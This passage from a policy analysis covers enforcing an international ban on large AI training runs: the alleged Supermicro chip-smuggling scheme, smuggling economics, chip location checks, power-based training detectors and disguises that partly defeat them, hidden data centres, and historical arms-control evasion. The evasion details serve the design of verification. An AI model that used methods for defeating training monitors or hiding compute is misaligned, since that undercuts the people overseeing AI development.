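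This check works because selling the chips is legal in China, so Chinese customs officers have little reason to hide them. A government that was secretly breaking a ban it had signed could have its customs officers record the servers as something else. The coalition would then need shipping records or informants. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit networks, used shipping records to find 50 shipments of Nvidia chips diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Together the shipments were worth only $13.4 million, but C4ADS thinks its figures almost certainly understate the trade.

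A loss of 3 per cent, or 660,000 chips, may be tolerable for the United States, which mainly wants to stay ahead of China, but it would be far too much under the MIRI draft treaty's limits. It is 33 times the 20,000 chips that a single owner would need to carry out a prohibited training run in about 35 hours.

### The Supermicro case

The fullest public account of a large smuggling operation comes from an indictment that US prosecutors unsealed in March 2026. They charged three people connected with Supermicro, a Californian server maker: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, one of its founders; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. They did not charge the company. Sun has since admitted his part, but the rest of what follows is allegation.

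According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their final user. Supermicro assembled many of them in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan. The Southeast Asian company then had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. At least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

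New US export rules were due to take effect on 13 May. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*, quotes a message that Liaw allegedly sent to an executive of the pass-through company: "We need to speed these up before May 13!" If the prosecutors are right, the approaching deadline sped up the smuggling before the rules could start to reduce it.

Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious and held up some shipments. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* describes how Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases so that the pass-through company would appear to have enough space for its servers. For a stricter audit in August 2025, the group filled warehouses with non-working replica servers. Sun reported afterwards that the audit had covered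 2,107 units. Gerut adds that the compliance worker was away at the time, being entertained at the pass-through company's expense.

A Commerce Department officer inspected the servers in December 2025. Before the visit, prosecutors say, Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto the dummies, and a surveillance camera filmed them.

Dummies could pass these inspections because inspectors only counted boxes and labels. Requiring the machines to run a program would have exposed the dummies. The deception was expensive and risky. Sun allegedly expected to need about 100 people to stage the August audit, and any of them could have gone to the authorities. Even so, prosecutors say the scheme began around October 2023, almost two and a half years before they announced the charges.

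On 8 October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that Sun faces sentencing in September 2027, Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court. A less reliable account, Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, puts Liaw's trial in March 2027.

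Other governments have followed. Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026) relays a report that Taiwan had indicted nine people, reportedly including an Nvidia manager, for allegedly forging documents to hide server exports. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* reports that Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry complained in November that Supermicro had given its investigators only limited help, which the company disputes.

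### What smuggling pays

A simple calculation gives the price at which smuggling pays. Suppose a smuggler buys each shipment for a cost *C*, sells it for *C*(1 + *m*), where *m* is the markup, and loses a share *p* of shipments to seizure. With no other losses, the smuggler breaks even when

(1 − *p*)(1 + *m*) = 1, so *m* = *p* / (1 − *p*)

To break even, a smuggler needs a markup of 25 per cent if customs officers seize a fifth of the shipments, and 100 per cent if they seize half. The same formula also gives the share of shipments a smuggler can lose at a given markup without losing money. Epoch AI lists both a purchase and a resale price for two sales, and says that chips in China can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price.

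| Price in China | Markup | Share of shipments a smuggler could lose |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 chips bought for $180 million, sold for $230 million | 28% | 22% |
| 1.5 times the manufacturer's price | 50% | 33% |
| Twice the manufacturer's price | 100% | 50% |
| About 2,000 chips bought for $50 million, sold for $103 million | 106% | 51% |

Smugglers also pay for transport, brokers and false documents, so they could afford to lose somewhat less than the table suggests. Seizures still look much too rare to stop them. In June 2026 Malaysian customs officers intercepted 72 servers worth $13 million at Kuala Lumpur airport, according to OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026). That sum is 0.4 per cent of the $3.2 billion gap in the Malaysian trade figures.

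A coalition could use black-market chip prices to judge how well its enforcement was working. A rising markup would suggest that smuggling was becoming riskier, although prices would also rise if more people wanted chips.

Prison adds a cost that depends little on the size of the shipment. Let *F* be the expected cost of punishment, which is the chance of conviction multiplied by what the smuggler would pay to avoid it. The break-even markup becomes

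*m* = (*p* + *F*/*C*) / (1 − *p*)

If a smuggler has a 10 per cent chance of conviction and would give $20 million to stay out of prison, *F* is $2 million. With a fifth of shipments seized, the risk of prison raises the break-even markup from 25 to 30 per cent on a $50 million order, and from 25 to 525 per cent on a $500,000 order. Prison should therefore deter small traders much more than large ones. Large operations do involve more witnesses, which raises the chance of conviction, and judges give longer sentences for larger crimes. But the most serious charge in the Supermicro case carries at most 20 years, whether the servers were worth $5 million or $2.5 billion.

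Fines have been small by comparison. In 2006 Supermicro pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran through a distributor in Dubai. The company's three penalties totaled about $455,000, based on Gerut's figures, and the sentencing memo called the fines sufficient to deter other companies.

Prison threatens only people the police can reach, and someone who buys smuggled chips in China breaks no Chinese law. An international ban could make the purchase a crime everywhere, but that would not help against a government, which can protect its agents and does not need to make a profit. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, 20,000 H100s would cost about $620 million, or $1.2 billion at double the price. A large state could easily afford that for a secret military programme, so higher prices would drive out private buyers first.

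### More inspectors and records of resale

CNAS compared the profits from three reported smuggling cases, about $140 million, with the roughly $55 million a year that the Commerce Department's export control bureau had for enforcement. It supported raising the bureau's whole budget from $191 million to $313 million. More inspectors would help, but training and unannounced visits matter too, since the inspector who went to see the Supermicro servers was allegedly shown dummies. CNAS also wanted to pay informants, as a similar programme for financial crime does. That programme had helped the US government collect at least $7 billion in penalties since 2011. A smuggling operation that needs 100 people to stage an audit looks especially vulnerable to such rewards.

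Another CNAS proposal would require owners to notify the US government whenever they exported or resold a controlled chip. If a chip later turned up somewhere it wasn't allowed, investigators could question its last declared owner. Governments along the route could also keep their own records. Fortune (2025) reported that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. Investigators would probably catch careless resellers with these notices, but a front company could file false ones, as the front company in the Supermicro case allegedly did with leases.

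### Location checks on chips

A trusted server can help to prove where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply, which contains a code based on a secret key that no other chip has. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives after five milliseconds, the round trip is at most 1,000 kilometres and the chip is within 500 kilometres of the server. Slow connections can only make a chip look further away than it is. A chip in Shenzhen therefore could not pass for one in southern Malaysia, some 2,500 kilometres away.

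The method would work less well near a border. Hanoi, for example, is only about 150 kilometres from China, and ordinary network delays could hide a difference of that size. The owner could also disconnect the chip. Inspectors would notice that it had stopped replying, but they would not know where to look or whether the chip had just broken. Anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could send its replies from another place.

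The US Congress came close to requiring such checks in late 2026. The Chip Security Act would make exporters equip advanced chips with a mechanism that helps verify whether they have been diverted. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the idea "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

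The blogger Rehman (2026) examines the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. According to her *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the Commerce Department could choose periodic inspections instead of signal-based checks, and would have up to a year to impose the requirement. She argues that inspections should come at random or at very short notice because an owner who knows the date can prepare, as the Supermicro allegations suggest.

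On 3 December the last committee chairman with a say agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, Eastland reports, citing people familiar with the talks. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet passed this one. The package also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more control over chip exports, and the Match Act, which would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

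### Checks on cloud customers

None of these measures stops a foreign customer from renting chips that stay where they are. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, described Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, used Nvidia chips in data centres there and planned to take the finished models home. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, published in April 2026, excludes such rentals, which US rules generally allowed at the time. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) reports that Chinese cloud companies have also been expanding in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

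The US government began to close this gap in November. Kasanmascheff, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, explains that a Commerce Department rule in force since 19 November requires a licence for certain chip shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. An operator that already has the chips may also need a licence if it takes on such a customer. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would let the department license remote use directly.

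Such rules depend on cloud companies knowing who their customers are. The Diplomat's *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem* (2025) argues that Malaysia should extend its trade law to computer rental and make data centre operators check their clients' identities. A customer could still use a front company or split its work among several providers, and a provider that wanted the business might not check closely.

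Rented chips are safer for a coalition than sold ones. The provider knows where they are, keeps records of their use and can cut off a customer within hours, whereas a sold chip can be smuggled and may then work for its new owner for years.

### Controls and domestic production

Critics of export controls argue that they speed up the development of a rival chip industry. A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which can spend the money on better chips and learn from the customer's complaints. *Escape Velocity*, an analysis by the consultancy Futurum, reports that Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips rose from $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 to $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI accepts part of the argument, and expects Chinese AI companies to expose faults in Huawei's software that Huawei can then fix.

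The usual reply is that Huawei remains far behind. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. These chips are much weaker than Nvidia's, so the 2026 output would equal about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips but could not complete the run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

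Memory is Huawei's main constraint. Only about 240,000 of its chips this year will use high-bandwidth memory made in China, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign memory to run out before 2027. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei would produce around a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. If it also smuggled in ten times as much memory as its domestic suppliers provided, its output would still be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

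It is also unclear how much of Huawei's growth the controls have caused. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018, four years before the United States restricted AI chips in general. The Chinese government has also limited foreign competition. IFP, a Washington think tank, notes that Chinese regulators banned purchases of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed for China, ostensibly to promote domestic chips. The controls have probably added to the demand for domestic chips that Beijing was already creating, while limits on chipmaking machines and memory have held back supply.

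This debate is about who leads the AI race, but a ban would have to meet a stricter standard. A country that made 4 per cent of Nvidia's output would be far behind in the race, but 880,000 H100-equivalents a year would fill a 20,000-chip cluster every eight days. Huawei's weaker software would make such a cluster slower than its rating, though probably not slow enough to keep it within the MIRI limits for long. If China joined the ban, inspectors could count new chips at SMIC's factories and check the output of a few memory makers. If China refused, the coalition could slow Huawei by withholding chipmaking machines and memory, but it could not stop production without attacking the factories.

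## Inspecting for hidden programmes

A coalition that controlled the chip factories would still have to find out what people did with the chips. Inspectors would have to check that declared data centres did only permitted work, and they would also have to find any chips that might be in undeclared buildings. A government that wanted to cheat could use either kind of site, whichever was easier, so strict control of declared sites would achieve little if inspectors could not find the undeclared ones.

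*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND that has not had formal peer review, builds a detailed plan around these two tasks. It proposes six "layers" of checks: security features in the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Ideally, each layer could catch a violation alone. The plan is designed for projects that use thousands of chips for months, so even a perfect version would not enforce the MIRI draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s.

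An earlier survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), found that inspectors and cameras could be used immediately but that most other methods needed years of development. The table roughly compares the main methods.

| Method | What it can detect | Scale | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Undeclared chips, forbidden work | Any site they can enter | Ready | Owners can refuse entry or prepare for a visit |
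| Cameras | People moving or altering equipment | Any declared site | Ready | They cover only the places where inspectors put them |
| Satellite and heat images | Construction, large cooling equipment | About 10,000 H100-equivalents or more | Ready | Underground or disguised sites |
| Power use | Training at declared sites, large steady demand elsewhere | Large clusters | Records ready, training detectors still experimental | Factories with similar demand, private generators |
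| Supplier records | Chips and cooling equipment with no known user | Small orders too, if records are complete | Ready for large makers | False buyers and smuggling |
| Interviews | Accounts that don't match | Projects with many staff | Ready | Loyal or rehearsed staff |
| Whistleblowers | Any violation that staff know about | Projects with many staff | Nearly ready | Fear, small vetted teams |
| Intelligence | Any violation | Depends on the agency | Ready | Counter-intelligence, evidence that is hard to share |

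### Checking declared data centres

Inspectors would count the chips, compare serial numbers with the declaration and install cameras to record anyone moving equipment. The dummy servers in the Supermicro case show why inspectors should also have the machines run a program. Even then, they would know only that the chips were real, not what the operator did with them.

Inspectors can check an operator's records of what each chip did by re-running a random sample of the jobs on a separate computer and comparing the results. They also add up the declared jobs to see if these account for all the computing the site could have done. At a large site, a small error in this sum could hide a violation. If the operator of 10,000 H100s left 5 per cent of their capacity unexplained, that would equal 500 chips, which could reach the MIRI draft's upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 58 days at the cautious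 rate used earlier.

Neither government would let the other take its companies' models and data home for checking, so the two would have to build and guard the separate computer together, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Power meters would reveal fewer of an operator's secrets. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Chips that answer customers have no shared rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter on a data centre's power supply, outside the operator's control. From five minutes of readings, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. At that rate, a site that did no training would still set off almost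 three false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to combine many readings.

Kimpson and colleagues then tested eight ways to disguise the rhythm. Only one defeated the method, but over a whole day the method still caught at least 87 per cent of runs disguised this way. In small training experiments, this disguise also required roughly two to four times as much computing for the same result. These results are promising, but the power readings came from a computer model, and no one has yet tried the method on a real data centre. Other equipment with a regular cycle could also cause false alarms.

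Inspectors could also make training impractical by limiting traffic between machines, since training needs far more of it than answering questions does. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a site into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The site could keep serving customers, and its existing equipment would need only small modifications. But training methods like DiLoCo, which need little traffic between groups, would weaken this restriction.

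A few companies, which *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes as a small group of engineers, are turning such ideas into products. According to *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (Free Times, 2026), Lucid Computing is writing software that runs in a protected part of an AI chip and reports whether the chip is being used for training, and Amodo Design re-runs parts of a job to confirm that a site is using an approved model. Both methods need the inspected party's cooperation, and neither can find a hidden data centre.

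In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that produces a mathematical proof that a particular model wrote a particular answer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that checking a proof takes about 17 seconds, but producing one takes about 72 times as much computing as running the model normally. Inspectors could limit the extra computing to about 7 per cent by asking for proofs of one answer in a thousand. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026), Anthropic thinks such proofs could help to check compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. The proofs would show that a declared answer was genuine, but not what the site's other chips were doing.

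Critics point out that arms inspectors have usually had something physical to measure. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which had an identical first stage, and inspectors told the two apart by their neutron emissions. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) argues that a model's weights give no comparable sign of whether it would escalate a conflict. This is a serious problem for a treaty about how military AI may behave, but it matters less for a ban on training, because a large training run needs chips and electricity that inspectors can measure.

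If governments adopted a ban before verification tools were ready, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. David (in Somerville) (2026) reaches this conclusion in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, though he says he is not an expert and used AI heavily in his research. This fits Scher and Thiergart's view that physical access can often replace missing technology, since an inspector can quite easily confirm that a building has no power. Victors might accept such a shutdown in the defeated country but would be much less willing to close their own data centres. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, calls for the US government to speed up work on verification tools now, while it is still unclear whether a slowdown would be wise.

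### Finding undeclared data centres

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre must be to escape each detection method. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or other large equipment that looks out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. In a test, a program for recognising data centres found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

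This limit comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. It also assumes that nobody is hiding the site. If a government is hiding one, Koopmanschap and Barten think the coalition could not rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The 20,000 missing chips in the earlier example would fall within that range.

Electricity records have much the same limit. A power company would notice a steady demand of 10 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills and chip factories have similar demand, as do cryptocurrency mines, of which US officials have identified 137. A government hiding a data centre could also order its power company to keep quiet.

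Satellite heat images would be unlikely to reveal a submerged data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents except in shallow, calm water, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026). But large training runs need constant repairs, and technicians can't easily reach a sealed capsule on the seabed. Meta's run for Llama 3.1 405B had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. The project would also need submarine power cables, which perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay. Teague and colleagues therefore consider underground sites and disguised buildings on land more likely. They think satellites would have the best chance of spotting an undersea project while people were building or repairing it.

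Epoch AI has been using permits and satellite pictures to catalogue the largest data centres, mostly ones whose owners were not hiding them. By November 2025 its catalogue covered only an estimated 15 per cent of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings, because few companies make the chips and many small sites can now train a model together. Sales records would help most. Koopmanschap and Barten found that Epoch AI could link about 15.7 million of some 20 million chips to the companies that owned them, and they expect further work to reduce the number of untraced chips to around a million. A million chips would still be enough for many secret clusters, but if the coalition then controlled all new chips, it would need to search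 for hidden stocks only once.

A secret programme also needs people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors in the technical reports for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many of the people who built and maintained the data centres. Whistleblower programmes could offer staff anonymity, money and regular private meetings with inspectors. Interviews might expose a violation even if nobody wanted to reveal it, because a large group finds it hard to keep a false story consistent. But a government could limit the work to a small, loyal and closely watched team.

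Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, cameras, suppliers' information and site visits only as supplements to their six layers, because a determined government could evade each of these methods. They can still be useful together, since hiding from one may create evidence for another. For example, an underground data centre is harder to see from above but takes more builders, any of whom might talk.

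### Germany, 1920 to 1927

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, military aircraft, submarines and poison gas. The Inter-Allied Military Control Commission began inspections in 1920 and oversaw the destruction of tens of thousands of artillery pieces and millions of rifles. German liaison officers accompanied the inspectors and often knew in advance where they were going. Some units and factories hid weapons. Inspections largely stopped for more than a year after French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr in January 1923.

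The German army moved some of its most sensitive work to the Soviet Union, where the commission had no right to go. In 1922 the aircraft maker Junkers agreed to set up a factory at Fili, near Moscow. From 1925 the army ran a secret flying school at Lipetsk, and later a tank school near Kazan and a site for testing poison gas. Officers nominally left the army before travelling there as civilians. In return, the Soviet army got access to German technology and training.

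A dispute over money helped expose the arrangement. Junkers had lost heavily at Fili, wanted compensation from the German government and circulated a memorandum among members of parliament. On 3 December 1926, four years after the Junkers agreement, the *Manchester Guardian* reported the secret cooperation. The Social Democrat Philipp Scheidemann raised it in parliament on 16 December, and the government fell the next day.

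By then the Allies had already agreed to withdraw the commission because they wanted better relations with Germany. The last inspectors left at the end of January 1927, but the schools in the Soviet Union stayed open until 1933. A defeated country today could rent computing power abroad or send its researchers to a friendly state, so inspectors would need the right to inspect in other countries too.

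### Iraq, 1991 to 1998

After the Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) could go anywhere in Iraq without notice, and it used helicopters and an American spy plane. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which handled the nuclear inspections, had visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites throughout the 1980s without discovering a secret programme to enrich uranium, although some of the work took place in other buildings at a research centre it inspected. In June 1991, four months after the fighting ended, inspectors photographed lorries carrying enrichment equipment away from a military site while Iraqi soldiers fired into the air. Iraq admitted to the programme in July.

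UNSCOM inspectors took four years to uncover Iraq's biological weapons. They visited the main factory, Al Hakam, in 1991, but Iraq claimed it made animal feed. UNSCOM then obtained foreign suppliers' sales records, which showed that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of material for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes of it. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted putting the agents into bombs and missile warheads, and handed over hundreds of thousands of pages of documents.

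UNSCOM had uncovered most of what Iraq was hiding, but it could not prove that nothing remained. Its inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. New inspectors searched several hundred sites between November 2002 and March 2003 and found no stocks. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, and investigators established that the suspected stocks were gone only once the country was under occupation. Iraq had told so many lies, and had so few records of the destruction in 1991, that it had had little chance of convincing anyone before the invasion.

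### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned making and storing biological weapons but did not provide for inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its weapons programme. In 1973 it began to set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that appeared to be part of the civilian drug industry. Biopreparat and the army's own institutes together employed tens of thousands of people.

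In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The US government publicly questioned this the following year, but the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had advised it on biological weapons, considered the Soviet account plausible. In 1992 he was able to visit the city with colleagues. They mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

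The best evidence came from a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. He fled to Britain in October 1989, 16 years after Biopreparat was founded, and gave outsiders their first detailed account of the network from inside. American and British experts visited several of its sites in January 1991, but staff had cleaned up beforehand and kept them away from some areas. In 1992, 19 years after the founding, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

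The Soviet case shows that a project's size may not expose it. Tens of thousands of people kept the programme secret, in a police state where they could not easily travel or speak to foreigners. In all three cases, informants or business records revealed things that site visits had missed. These cases can't show how often cheating succeeds, because nobody can count the programmes that stayed hidden.

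Taking four years to find a hidden programme would be far too slow for an AI ban. A government might need a year or two to build a secret data centre but only days or months to train a forbidden model there. Inspectors would do best to find the site during construction, when it needs the most deliveries and outside workers.

### Combining methods

Several weak detection methods can be effective together. Suppose three methods each have an independent 20 per cent chance of detecting a secret programme each year. The chance that all three miss it in one year is 0.8³, or 51 per cent, so the chance of detection is 49 per cent. Over three years, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.8⁹, or 87 per cent.

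These figures are probably too high, because one precaution can defeat several methods. A small, loyal team, for example, makes interviews, whistleblowers and spies all less likely to expose a programme. The chances of detection in different years are not independent either, because a programme that has escaped detection for a year is probably better hidden than most. To allow for this, suppose half of all secret programmes are careless and half careful. Each method has a 35 per cent chance per year of catching a careless programme and a 5 per cent chance of catching a careful one, so the average is still 20 per cent.

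| Programme | Detected within one year | Detected within three years |
|---|---|---|
| All equally well hidden | 49% | 87% |
| Careless | 73% | 98% |
| Careful | 14% | 37% |
| Average of careless and careful | 43% | 67% |

The average chance that a programme survives three years rises from 13 to 33 per cent, and nearly all the survivors are careful ones. These are also likely to be the most dangerous, since a government with the money and discipline to hide a site well can probably use it well. A coalition would gain more from a new detection method if it failed for different reasons than the methods already in use. If it already had satellites, for instance, it should probably fund informants next.

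### False alarms

A search also flags innocent sites. Suppose there are 1,000 suspect sites, of which 2 are real, and a test flags 90 per cent of real sites and 5 per cent of innocent ones. It would flag about 50 innocent sites. The figure of 1,000 may be realistic, since Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide.

real sites flagged: 2 × 0.9 = 1.8

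innocent sites flagged: 998 × 0.05 = 49.9

The test therefore flags about 52 sites, of which about 2 are real. An accusation based on the test alone would be wrong about 96 per cent of the time. If inspectors applied a second, equally accurate test to the 52, only about 4 would remain, but the chance that both real sites were still on the list would fall from 81 to 66 per cent. The second test would also have to make different mistakes from the first. A cryptocurrency mine that looks like an AI data centre in a heat image will also look like one in electricity records, so checking those records would not rule it out.

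Inspectors would have to visit the flagged sites and look inside, and how quickly they could do so would depend on how many visits the treaty allowed. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered the United States three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation. The two governments settled for a treaty that left out underground tests, the kind most likely to need such visits. Inspecting 52 sites would take more than seven years at seven visits a year, and more than seventeen at three.

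### Challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention has no such yearly quota. Any member can demand a challenge inspection, which is a visit to an undeclared site in another member's territory, and the accused government has no right to refuse. The convention's executive council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. Yet no member requested a challenge inspection between 1997, when the convention took effect, and 2025, even though some governments accused others of keeping secret weapons.

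Governments have several reasons not to request an inspection. They may have to reveal secret intelligence to identify the right building. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser is embarrassed, and the accused, who now looks innocent, may demand an inspection in return. Members have preferred to ask questions privately, and they have used other procedures to investigate reported attacks. The right to inspect may still have deterred some cheating, but nobody can measure that effect. Governments may also be more reluctant to use the right because nobody has used it before.

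The procedure would also be slow compared with AI training. The inspected government gets at least 12 hours' notice and can keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. In that time, 20,000 H100s could complete three training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP each, and staff could copy the weights elsewhere and erase the originals. Removing 20,000 chips without leaving traces would be much harder. A challenge inspection for AI should therefore look mainly for equipment, and inspectors or cameras would have to watch the exits as soon as the inspection is requested.

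### Military and commercial secrets

Inspectors who can tell whether a data centre is breaking the rules may also learn how its owner trains models, which customers it serves and what work it does for the armed forces. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argued that recent research on new monitoring technology had dealt almost entirely with its benefits for transparency and neglected the security risks. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the work of UNSCOM, the UN weapons inspection body in Iraq, to eavesdrop on the Iraqi leadership. The reports seemed to confirm Iraq's long-standing claim that the inspectors were spying.

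Daley thinks better monitoring tools could even make an agreement harder to reach. A government that fears spying provides less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the treaty then use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. AI adds to the problem because it can work out secrets from records that look harmless, including old ones. Daley suggests that both sides test their monitoring tools together, before negotiating positions become fixed, to find out what the tools detect and what they leak. He argues that this would slow the cycle but not end it.

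Baker and colleagues hope operators can provide evidence of compliance without revealing their secrets. A sealed computer that both governments had examined could receive the operator's records, run an agreed test and report only whether the site had passed. This would work quite well for commercial secrets. Military secrets are harder to protect because inspections would still show an enemy where to attack, as they would have under the Baruch Plan.

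Some people object to the domestic side of inspection as well. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (July 2026) defends Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China, against the charge that it would create a global surveillance system. It compares registering and inspecting chip factories, buyers and data centres to existing rules for medicines like Xanax. The comparison is fair for the paperwork, but Plan A would also let either government halt the chips' work at any time, whereas drug regulators cannot shut down a rival country's pharmacies. China has already shown its distrust of such controls. Free Times notes that China rebuked Nvidia in 2025 after American lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely.

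Concerns about secrecy would be a much smaller obstacle to inspections in a defeated country, because the victors would not have to open their own sites in return. But the defeated government would have strong reasons to obstruct the inspectors, as Germany and Iraq did, and the victors might use the inspections to take its companies' technology.

Inspection rights between equals would have to be mutual, so the United States and China would probably begin with measures that reveal little, such as power meters, chip records and a small number of visits. These might detect a very large secret programme in time, but they would have a good chance of missing a site with 20,000 chips. Both governments would have to decide whether to accept that risk, and a government that had just suffered an AI attack might refuse.

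## Small autonomous weapons and the trade in their parts

A search for hidden data centres would not find a workshop that builds small autonomous weapons, because the workshop needs little electricity and its suppliers also sell to hobbyists and robotics companies. These weapons would survive a ban on advanced AI, and most would stay legal unless governments agreed on a separate ban. However, armies might not be able to keep building them by the million, because the cheapest parts come mostly from China.

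### Four levels of autonomy

People use the term "autonomous drone" for machines that leave very different tasks to a person.

| Level | What a person does | What the drone does alone | Use in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Finds the target and steers to impact | Keeps itself stable in the air | Most drone strikes |
| Automatic final guidance | Finds and marks the target | Steers the last few hundred metres, or up to about 2 km | Daily combat use |
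| Target selection without a person | Sends the drone to an area | Finds, chooses and attacks a target | A few reported cases |
| Coordinated groups | Gives one order to several drones | Adjusts its route or timing to the others | Trials and limited use |

The International Committee of the Red Cross's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. A drone with automatic final guidance falls outside this definition because a person has already chosen the target, but the same camera and processor could be used in a drone that selects its own targets.

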